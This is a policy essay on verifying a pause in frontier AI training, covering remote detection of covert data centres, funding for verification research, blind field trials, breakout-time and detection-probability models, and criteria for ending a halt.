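The gateway records only what passes through the cables it is attached to. If a state trains a model in an undeclared building, that building will have no gateway, and every record from the declared sites will still pass verification. Cankaya and colleagues state that undeclared computing is outside the scope of their work. The device might hinder a secret site that relied on a declared cluster for training data, but it could not reveal the site's existence or location.

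This affects how a programme should divide its budget, because a careful cheat will use whichever route is less well watched. Yet of IFP's six recommendations on verification technology, five mainly concern equipment for known data centres and only one concerns remote monitoring. Intelligence agencies may already be doing more secret research on remote monitoring than outsiders know, but outside researchers cannot check its quality or build on it.

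### A field of fewer than 100 people

IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. The proposal for the three-month interim deal counts fewer than 100 full-time workers, including those who think about monitoring more broadly. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers. In his draft design for a monitoring system, Cankaya attributes the slow progress partly to a shortage of people and partly to the lack of a shared goal.

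The staff shortage is probably worst for remote detection, which needs image analysts, power engineers, customs investigators and people who have worked in arms control, few of whom have worked on AI. A computer scientist can learn to build a network tap in months, but learning how a state hides a building takes years of work in another field.

There seems to be no published total for the field's funding. At $300,000 a year per person, including overheads, 50 to 100 people would cost $15 million to $30 million a year, but this is only a guess from the headcount. Hardware could easily cost more than staff. IFP puts a single modern AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at over $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes at tens of millions, which could equal the whole field's staff spending for a year.

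Some neighbouring fields have more money. A fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, has reached £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from governments, companies and charities. The British research agency ARIA runs a programme called Scaling Trust, which Granted, a company that tracks grants, puts at £50 million. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for tools that let AI agents negotiate and verify things with each other, which may produce useful cryptography but will not help locate data centres.

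### The proposed consortium

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium to coordinate the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, would run it jointly with the AI industry. The consortium would decide which claims monitors need to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, provide test hardware, and advise diplomats on what an agreement could realistically require. It would also build a pilot data centre to show that the separate devices work together at an acceptable cost.

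A charity could set up such a consortium alone, but IFP wants the government involved from the start. Rival companies might not cooperate otherwise, and officials know best which rules they may later want to negotiate. IFP concedes that an American government programme could make other governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed matters more. That is reasonable for early prototypes but riskier for a finished system, because Chinese engineers would have to trust it too and would probably want to take part in the testing.

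The consortium would offer prizes for well-defined problems. A sponsor might ask entrants to work out from power and temperature readings whether a cluster was training a model or serving users. IFP expects this to be easy when nobody is hiding anything, so it would reward methods that still work despite tampering. Its precedent is ZPrize, a set of industry-funded competitions that paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs. Average speeds rose 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, depending on the category, with gains of up to 150-fold in one category.

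A larger contest would give each team its own cluster of, for example, less than 1 MW. The teams, which might be companies or national AI institutes, would sign mock agreements such as "only inference, no pre-training" and install whatever monitors they liked. They could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one. At the 1.5 kW per chip of xAI's first Colossus data centre, 1 MW would support nearly 700 H100s. That is plenty for testing network taps, but a cluster that small would be barely detectable by satellite, so researchers would learn little about remote detection from the contest.

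IFP proposes adding separate programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. It prefers pursuing several approaches in parallel to following one plan, because most of the promising ideas do not yet have working prototypes.

### Paying for the work during a halt

The interim deal proposal predicts that a frightened government will spend without much restraint, as it did on Covid vaccines under Operation Warp Speed. The federal government spent about $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief, and a tiny fraction of that would far exceed everything ever spent on AI verification. The proposal also predicts that the number of people in the field will grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

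Money can fund parallel attempts, and much of Operation Warp Speed consisted of doing that for vaccines. But verification has few prototypes and no standard test, whereas vaccine makers had promising candidates from years of earlier research and regulators already knew how to run a trial. If 10,000 newcomers joined 100 specialists for a three-month halt, the specialists would spend most of it teaching.

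A halt would also affect the companies that might be asked to pay. IFP reports that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. If a halt covered only training, they could sell some of the spare capacity, and their revenue might rise at first. Investment would probably fall, though, because investors are paying for future models. A total shutdown would also cut off revenue from inference.

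Public money avoids this problem but may take time to arrive. An American president could redirect existing funds more quickly than Congress could approve new ones. The National Science Foundation has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a programme for independent research organisations, and IFP suggests using part of that money. Verification research would have to compete with other fields for it.

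Companies could also lend staff and computing power, both of which a halt would make cheaper. A precedent is the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that uses AI for science. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports pledges from 11 companies, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Compute credits could pay for test runs and recomputation, but not for satellite images or customs investigators, so a programme funded mainly by credits would tend to focus on on-site tools.

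A 0.1 per cent levy on investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could fund the programme. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the four companies planned to invest about $725 billion that year, so the levy would raise about $725 million. That could pay for 500 specialists at $400,000 each and five test clusters at $50 million each, leaving $275 million for images, prizes and field trials. This would be generous for research but would not equip the world's data centres with verification hardware. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for that agreement would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

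If a halt halved investment, the same levy would raise only about $360 million. A charge on existing chips would bring in steadier revenue. It would raise $440 million a year if set at $20 for each of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. However, governments would need a chip register to collect it, and even a small charge gives owners a reason to leave chips off the register.

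These sums are small for the companies and governments concerned. Governments could choose to fund the research while training continued, so a shortage of money is a weak reason for a pause.

### A credible field trial

Unlike Epoch AI's survey, a trial of detecting covert training runs would need sites that somebody was trying to hide, and analysts who did not know how many of these sites there were.

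1. An independent organiser recruits sites of about 1.5, 15 and 150 MW, and randomly chooses which will carry out a training run.
2. Other sites serve as decoys. Some run inference, some do ordinary computing, and some are factories or cryptocurrency mines with similar cooling equipment.
3. A red team, paid separately from the people who build the detectors, hides the runs by any legal means.
4. Analysts receive a region to search and a deadline. They submit a list of suspected sites, with a probability for each, before the organiser reveals anything.
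5. The organiser publishes the rates of misses and false alarms for each size of site, including the embarrassing ones.
6. The red team studies the results, and the trial begins again.

Analysts should get one score for finding sites and another for working out what the sites are doing. The locations of 150 MW sites are mostly public, so the trial would mainly test whether analysts could tell training from inference. For 1.5 MW sites, the difficulty would be finding them at all. An average across all sizes would hide this difference, and a government deciding where to set a legal limit needs to see it.

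The trial would need many sites. If analysts found all of ten hidden runs, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show a rate of at least 90 per cent, they would have to find 29 out of 29. To show a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, they would have to clear about 300 decoys without a mistake. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a real search. In a country with 1,000 similar-looking sites, three of them covert, analysts who caught 90 per cent of covert sites would find about three and raise about ten false alarms.

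At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 29 week-long runs on 10,000 chips each would cost about $100 million. The same runs on 100,000 chips each would cost about $1 billion, so for large sites the organiser would have to rely on training that companies were doing anyway. Companies might agree to take part if the organiser kept their schedules confidential until the end of the trial.

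Part of this design already exists on a small scale. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Giving the red team that control is worth copying, because the builders of a detector tend to test it against the tricks they have thought of. However, the testbed is for on-site monitors, and a remote trial would need buildings in different places.

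No trial could fully imitate a hostile state. IFP thinks a mock competition could hardly match the skill of a leading intelligence service, and suggests a separate review on paper for attacks that a contest cannot stage, such as blackmailing an employee. Cankaya points out that a cheat could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise against it in secret. For both reasons, real detection rates would probably be lower than the published ones. Publishing the rates would also help cheats somewhat, so the organiser might release them but withhold details of the most successful disguises.

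### Test runs while training is banned

A halt would free hardware for trials, but it would also forbid the training runs that the trials need. Researchers could still develop detectors using recordings made before the halt, but these would become less useful as operators installed new chips, and nobody could go back to record what the original team had missed. A total shutdown would also stop lawful inference, leaving analysts without examples of normal use, although any data centre giving off heat would then be suspicious.

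The cheapest precaution is to record the last lawful training runs thoroughly before a halt begins. Researchers could install meters at several large sites, arrange infrared images, and note exactly when each run starts, pauses and ends.

After that, the parties could license test runs. In 1960, American and Soviet negotiators stalled over research explosions because each one might have improved a weapon. The problem should be easier for AI, because a training run can do realistic work without producing a useful model. An operator could repeat the training of an old model or train a new one on meaningless text. The chips would perform almost the same operations and draw almost the same power as in ordinary training. This would work less well for reinforcement learning, where the timing of the chips' work depends on the length of the model's answers.

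Many tests could also be short. A one-day run on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. That exceeds the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the run would need an exemption, but it is less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. If the chips completed one cycle of calculating and exchanging data each second, a power meter would record about 86,000 cycles in the day. Satellite tests might take a week or two because of clouds and the timing of passes.

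A licence could set the number of operations, name the code and data, admit the other side's inspectors for the whole run and require the operator to erase the weights afterwards. Amodo hopes to make it possible to verify that training follows agreed code and data, as such a licence would require. Until that technology works, inspectors would have to watch each run in person, which would be feasible for a few runs a year. The host could still learn something about operating large clusters, so the other side might demand an equal number of runs.

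### Would the research need a halt?

None of the projects described here waited for a pause. Amodo, for example, is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats samples of the computation. While companies keep training, researchers also have a steady supply of real runs to measure.

IFP argues for starting now because the research costs little if the dangers of automated AI research turn out to be small, and because if they turn out to be large, governments without better tools would have only crude options, such as shutdowns. Better tools would let governments restrict the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone. The same tools could help companies keep other promises, such as excluding certain virology data from their training sets. Harack and colleagues also expect early research to make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to each side's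 secrets, and David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty would be more likely if the tools were closer to ready.

According to the interim deal proposal, most of this work can wait. Once a president decided to act, far more money and senior experts would become available, so an hour spent on elaborate cryptography now is worth less than an hour spent then. The proposal still calls for researchers to prepare satellite and thermal monitoring, chip accounting and inspection procedures immediately, because a government would need them on the first day.

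The two positions differ much more over on-site devices than over remote tools. IFP would build both now, and expects intelligence agencies to do much of the work if a deal comes early. The interim deal proposal would postpone only the complicated on-site systems. Remote detection is therefore the part of the programme with the least reason to wait for a halt, though it makes up only a small share of the published proposals.

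Events in 2026 partly support the claim that resources follow political decisions. The July letter from employees of AI companies, which IFP says now has over 1,300 signatures, had produced no large public verification programme by the autumn. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September led to deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but those auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' own models, not look for hidden data centres. The Genesis pledges show that companies can find large sums for a programme the White House supports. Neither the accord nor the pledges required anyone to stop training, so the political decision that research needs may simply be a decision to pay for it.

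A halt might also help by freeing engineers and chips, slowing some of the changes that make detectors obsolete, and giving each side a strong reason to let the other test its instruments. The last benefit would be the hardest to get without a halt, because American researchers cannot learn from American sites alone how a Chinese data centre looks from space or how its chips behave.

Even joint tests do not strictly require a halt. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites as a model, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites while both countries continued testing. Washington and Beijing could begin similarly, with each naming a region, letting the other's analysts try to find and time a training run there, and then giving them the true answers.

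## How long the pause must last

A pause meant to produce better detection has to last until the research is done, and the research has to be done before a cheat can gain much from a covert run. The preparation time, P, covers developing detection tools, testing them, deploying them and agreeing on their use. The breakout time, B, is how long a cheat needs, from the start of a secret programme, to gain an advantage that others cannot undo. If a government with working tools takes F months to find the programme and R months to respond, it can stop a cheat who starts on the first day of the pause only if

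P + F + R < B

For example, development might take 12 months, trials six and deployment another six, while diplomats negotiate. Finding a covert programme might then take three months and responding to it one, for a total of 28 months. If the breakout time is shorter than that, interim checks have to make up the difference, either by exposing some programmes before the better tools are ready or by slowing cheats down, for instance by leaving them fewer chips.

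The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. Negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. One advocate of the same approach for AI wants a margin of two to three years, because a nominal three years might turn out to be one. If a leaked algorithm shortened the margin, this advocate would lower the permitted capability level, even if that meant destroying the weights of the best existing models.

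### Engineering estimates and political choices

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's one to two years is an engineering estimate of the time needed to prepare equipment for monitoring licensed data centres, after the two governments have located nearly all the chips and moved them there. It is not an estimate for remote detection. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations building this equipment, so he knows the work but may also be optimistic about it.

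Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Their scheme needs equipment installed at each site and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run checks without exposing secrets. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which may explain why their estimate is longer than Plan A's.

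The shortest engineering estimate is about a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether the buyers are legitimate, and what they use the chips for. The United States can make such checks a condition of sale, but it can't impose them this way on chips that China makes for itself.

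None of these estimates covers finding a hidden data centre from outside, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Seismologists needed about four years to find a promising way of identifying underground nuclear tests, and most of a decade to build an adequate system. Developing image searches for data centres should take less time, because the satellites already exist and the main task is to train and test the software. Extra money would help, but a team that needs infrared images from both summer and winter would still have to wait about six months between them.

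The other published lengths are mainly political choices. The interim deal allows about three months to reach a better deal, not to complete a research plan. Holliday told Nautilus that the hardwired pause would stop training for "maybe 10 years". MIRI's treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, could last decades because its end depends on progress in AI safety.

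Amodei has spoken of an extra year or two. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. On that view, the length of a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead, not on how long the detection research takes.

| Length | What it measures | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | The interim deal | Political choice |
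| About 1 year | Checks on exported chips | Engineering estimate |
| 1 to 2 years | Equipment for declared data centres in Plan A | Engineering estimate |
| An extra year or two | Amodei's slowdown | Political choice |
| A few years | Verified rules for data centres | Engineering estimate, including installation |
| About 10 years | The hardwired pause | Political choice |
| No fixed end, perhaps decades | MIRI's treaty | Depends on safety research |

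Some reasons to keep a pause short are political. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties held for decades but the Iran deal for barely two years, and recommends using any agreement within a decade or two. Companies would also push for an early end. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, so during a long pause the company would be paying for chips it could use only to serve customers.

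### How soon could a cheat catch up?

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that keeps training in secret while the leader pauses. The follower's speed is a + δG, where a is its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying the leader. If a stays constant, the gap closes after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Catching up takes longer than the original lag, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows. In the model's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. That figure should not count as independent evidence, since the paper takes it from the AI Futures Project and fits the model to it.

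The model also estimates how this time shrinks if both sides' computing power doubles every six months during the pause.

| Month in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Monthly chance of discovery that deters cheating | Monthly chance needed for 90% discovery in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 17% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 20% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 23% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 28% |
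| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 33% |

The deterrence figures are so low because of how the paper scores the outcomes. Each government gets 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other side catches it and both resume racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5, where q is the chance of discovery in time, so q must be at least about 32 per cent. At that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The final column shows how much better detection has to be if a rival wants to rely on catching a cheat rather than deterring one.

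With the paper's assumed monitoring costs, both governments are willing to pay for deterrence until about month 19. Halving the cost extends this to about month 32, and doubling it means they never agree. If the honest side needs two months to restart its own training, cooperation lasts only until month 11. If the deal also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable to both, and in the paper's illustration it lasts until month 25. The scores and costs are illustrative, so no treaty should rely on these dates. The more credible finding is the general pattern that the same level of monitoring gradually becomes inadequate if chips accumulate while capability stands still.

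The threat to resume training also has to be believable. Under the risks assumed in the paper's scenario, an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so a cheat who understands this has no reason to fear being caught. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until about month 10. People who think a race would be extremely dangerous therefore need some other penalty for cheating early in a pause.

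The AI Futures Project estimates a far longer breakout time. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitors would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a covert project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two estimates measure different things, because *Agreements Have a Clock* models a whole national programme that secretly resumes and only has to pass a frozen frontier. In that model, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader, after restarting, would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts. The estimate of more than a decade also depends on Plan A's restrictions on new algorithms, and a covert team that ignored them could need much less time.

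### What a monthly chance of discovery adds up to

If monitors have a probability p of finding a covert programme each month, and the months are independent, the probability of finding it within n months is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 5 per cent monthly chance adds up to a cumulative chance of 46 per cent after one year and 71 per cent after two. Over a three-month pause, the cumulative chance is only 14 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if the monthly chance is 20 per cent.

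Monitors usually want to find a covert run before it finishes, so the run's duration matters as well as the length of the pause. The results below are for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of Grok 4's.

| H100-equivalents | Duration | Discovery at 5% a month | Discovery at 20% a month | Monthly chance needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 29 days | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 22% | 66% | 38% |
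| 10,000 | 4 years | 91% | over 99% | 5% |

The four-year run looks easy to catch only because the calculation assumes the same monthly chance of detection for every site. A 15 MW site would be much harder to notice than a 750 MW one. But monitors may discover a programme before training begins. If the operator of the 146-day run first spent six months collecting chips and staff, a 5 per cent monthly chance would give a total chance of detection of about 43 per cent by the end of the run. An operator who already had a hidden data centre when the pause began would avoid most of that risk.

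In practice, a site's chances of discovery in different months are not independent. A site that looks like a warehouse in January still looks like one in February, and a loyal workforce usually stays loyal. Suppose half of all covert sites have a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month, while the other half are invisible to every available method. The average in the first month is 5 per cent, as before. But the chance of discovery after a year is 36 per cent, compared with 46 per cent if the months were independent. After two years it is 46 per cent instead of 71, and it never exceeds 50 per cent. If a covert site has gone unnoticed for a year, the probability that it is invisible has risen from 50 to 78 per cent.

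Links between months can also help monitors. A suspicious purchase in March makes a new substation in June more informative, and analysts can run improved software on images from the whole pause. A new method could therefore reveal within a week a covert run that older methods had missed for a year. But repeating a search with the same instruments adds much less than the formula suggests.

### Better algorithms make the target smaller

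If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C₀ operations today will need

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. At the threefold rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, 5 × 10^26 operations fall to about 6 × 10^25 after two years. If the rate were sixfold, they would fall to 1.4 × 10^25.

A cheater who needed 100,000 H100-equivalents for 146 days at the start would need about 11,000 for the same period two years later at the threefold rate, or about 2,800 at the sixfold rate. The power needed would fall from 150 MW to about 17 MW or 4 MW, respectively. Detection tools that could reliably find the original site might miss both later ones, so if researchers spend two years building a detector for today's frontier runs, it may be obsolete by the time they finish.

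The same arithmetic undermines fixed legal limits. A capability that needs 5 × 10^26 operations today would fit under MIRI's limit of 10^24 after about five years and eight months at the threefold rate, and after about three and a half years at the sixfold rate. MIRI's treaty lets the parties lower the limit, but each reduction gives monitors more clusters to find.

How much a halt would slow these gains is disputed. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter claimed, without offering measurements, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or computing power. If a halt on large runs eliminated 90 per cent of the threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, the requirement would fall only to about 4 × 10^26 after two years, compared with 1.7 × 10^26 if it eliminated half. Small experiments have produced many useful innovations,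 and existing models can already do some research through inference, so a halt could eliminate well under 90 per cent of the gain.

Another participant expected researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, as long as they could share ideas freely. This participant wanted penalties for spreading new methods, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then know of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The AI Futures Project side said Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

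Monitors could also check permitted training for new methods, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that this works only on monitored chips and cannot stop algorithmic progress in a secret data centre. Without better evidence, governments should plan for the threefold rate to continue rather than rely on a slowdown.

### Chips that accumulate during the halt

Pausing training does not by itself stop chip production. If computing power doubles every six months, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, it grows by about 40 per cent during a three-month pause and sixteenfold in two years. The chips stockpiled during a short pause hardly matter, but after several years the stockpile could make restarting training more dangerous than continuing it would have been.

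Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines this risk. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

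Banned algorithms would add to the danger, because a cheater could adopt all the published ones at once. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. Each would have more reason to fear that another would go first, and monitors would have days instead of months to detect an attempt.

These speeds are extrapolated from a rough estimate across four orders of magnitude, and some step in the research may not speed up with more chips. Forethought acknowledges that faster progress makes little difference if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly be fatal anyway. The speed matters most to people who think the present risk is moderate, since a stockpile could turn a gradual transition into an explosion.

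Forethought tentatively prefers to stop building chips and factories, and to let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be very hard politically. However, software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. A member of the Lightcone team who worked on Plan A also favours restricting the supply of computing power, and thinks that in many scenarios this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. A limit on new chips also keeps a covert programme's computing power from growing while researchers work on detection.

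### If only the United States paused

On 8 September 2026, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against an American pause. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Whether he is right depends on how long the pause would last. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind American ones. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at about six and a half months, and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. The interim deal proposal estimates that China is 8 to 10 months behind the most capable American models, after accounting for China's slower accumulation of chips. The proposal's guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up if American progress stopped.

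On these estimates, the United States could pause alone for three months and still be ahead. A year would use up most or all of its lead. If the detection research took two years, the pause would end roughly a year after China caught up. A US-only pause that preserved the lead would therefore be long enough for a crash effort on satellite searches or inspection procedures, but shorter than most published estimates of how long the engineering would take.

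The main uncertainty is how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. In the 12-month example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial speed. If the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, it catches up in six months. If it also has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. China is not in that position today, and Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Chan says Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI to improve other industries and are not aiming for human-level general intelligence. That may reduce the danger of a short American pause, although China could change its aim much faster than the United States could build a detection system.

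The United States could also slow down instead of stopping. In the same model, a leader that spends just under 1 per cent of its computing power on capability research can stay ahead indefinitely, because the follower's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at full speed. But the lead keeps shrinking, which leaves less time to react to a Chinese breakthrough. The result also relies on the assumption that China copies most of its progress.

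A unilateral pause might make a joint one more likely. Holliday thinks it could encourage China to take an interest. But it would not oblige China to admit inspectors or allow tests on its territory, which are the main things detection researchers would gain from a joint pause.

### Deciding when to stop

The parties could resume training under better monitoring or replace the pause with a longer agreement. Either way, they need to decide in advance what will trigger the change.

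A measured detection rate is the most direct test of whether the pause can end. For example, the parties could agree to resume training once blind trials show that analysts find 90 per cent of covert runs above a stated size. That size would have to fall every year to keep up with better algorithms. At the threefold annual rate of improvement, a system that passed with runs on 100,000 chips would have to pass with runs on 11,000 two years later. A government could also manipulate the result by hiding its test runs unusually well to prolong the pause, or badly to end it. Opponents of an agreement can always demand detection of smaller violations, as they did throughout the nuclear test talks.

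A deadline is much harder to manipulate, and it can discourage cheating. If the whole pause is shorter than the breakout time, an honest leader will resume training before a cheating follower can overtake it. With a breakout time of 12 months, the leader is protected during a three-month pause and even a ten-month one. A short pause does not protect the follower if the leader cheats. Nor does it protect either side if they start level, because any secret progress would put the cheat ahead at once. The deadline may also arrive before the detection tools are ready. Companies would spend the final months preparing their largest runs, and governments that had promised a short halt would find it awkward to ask for more time.

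A renewal vote is more flexible, but the outcome depends heavily on the default. If the pause expires unless both governments renew it, either can threaten to let it lapse to extract concessions. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the side that benefits from the freeze can keep it going. The officials who vote may also rely on secret intelligence they cannot show each other. Macmillan's suggestion in 1960, to extend the test halt if the research was making good progress, had a related weakness, because nobody had defined good progress.

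A combination would avoid some of these problems. The governments could agree to a three-month halt that both must vote to renew, publish new detection rates before each vote, and end the halt after about a year if a better-verified agreement has not already replaced it. They would have to fix the run sizes for the trials at the start, before either knew which result it would prefer. A government that had acquired more chips during the halt could still refuse to renew it, even if the detection research was going well.
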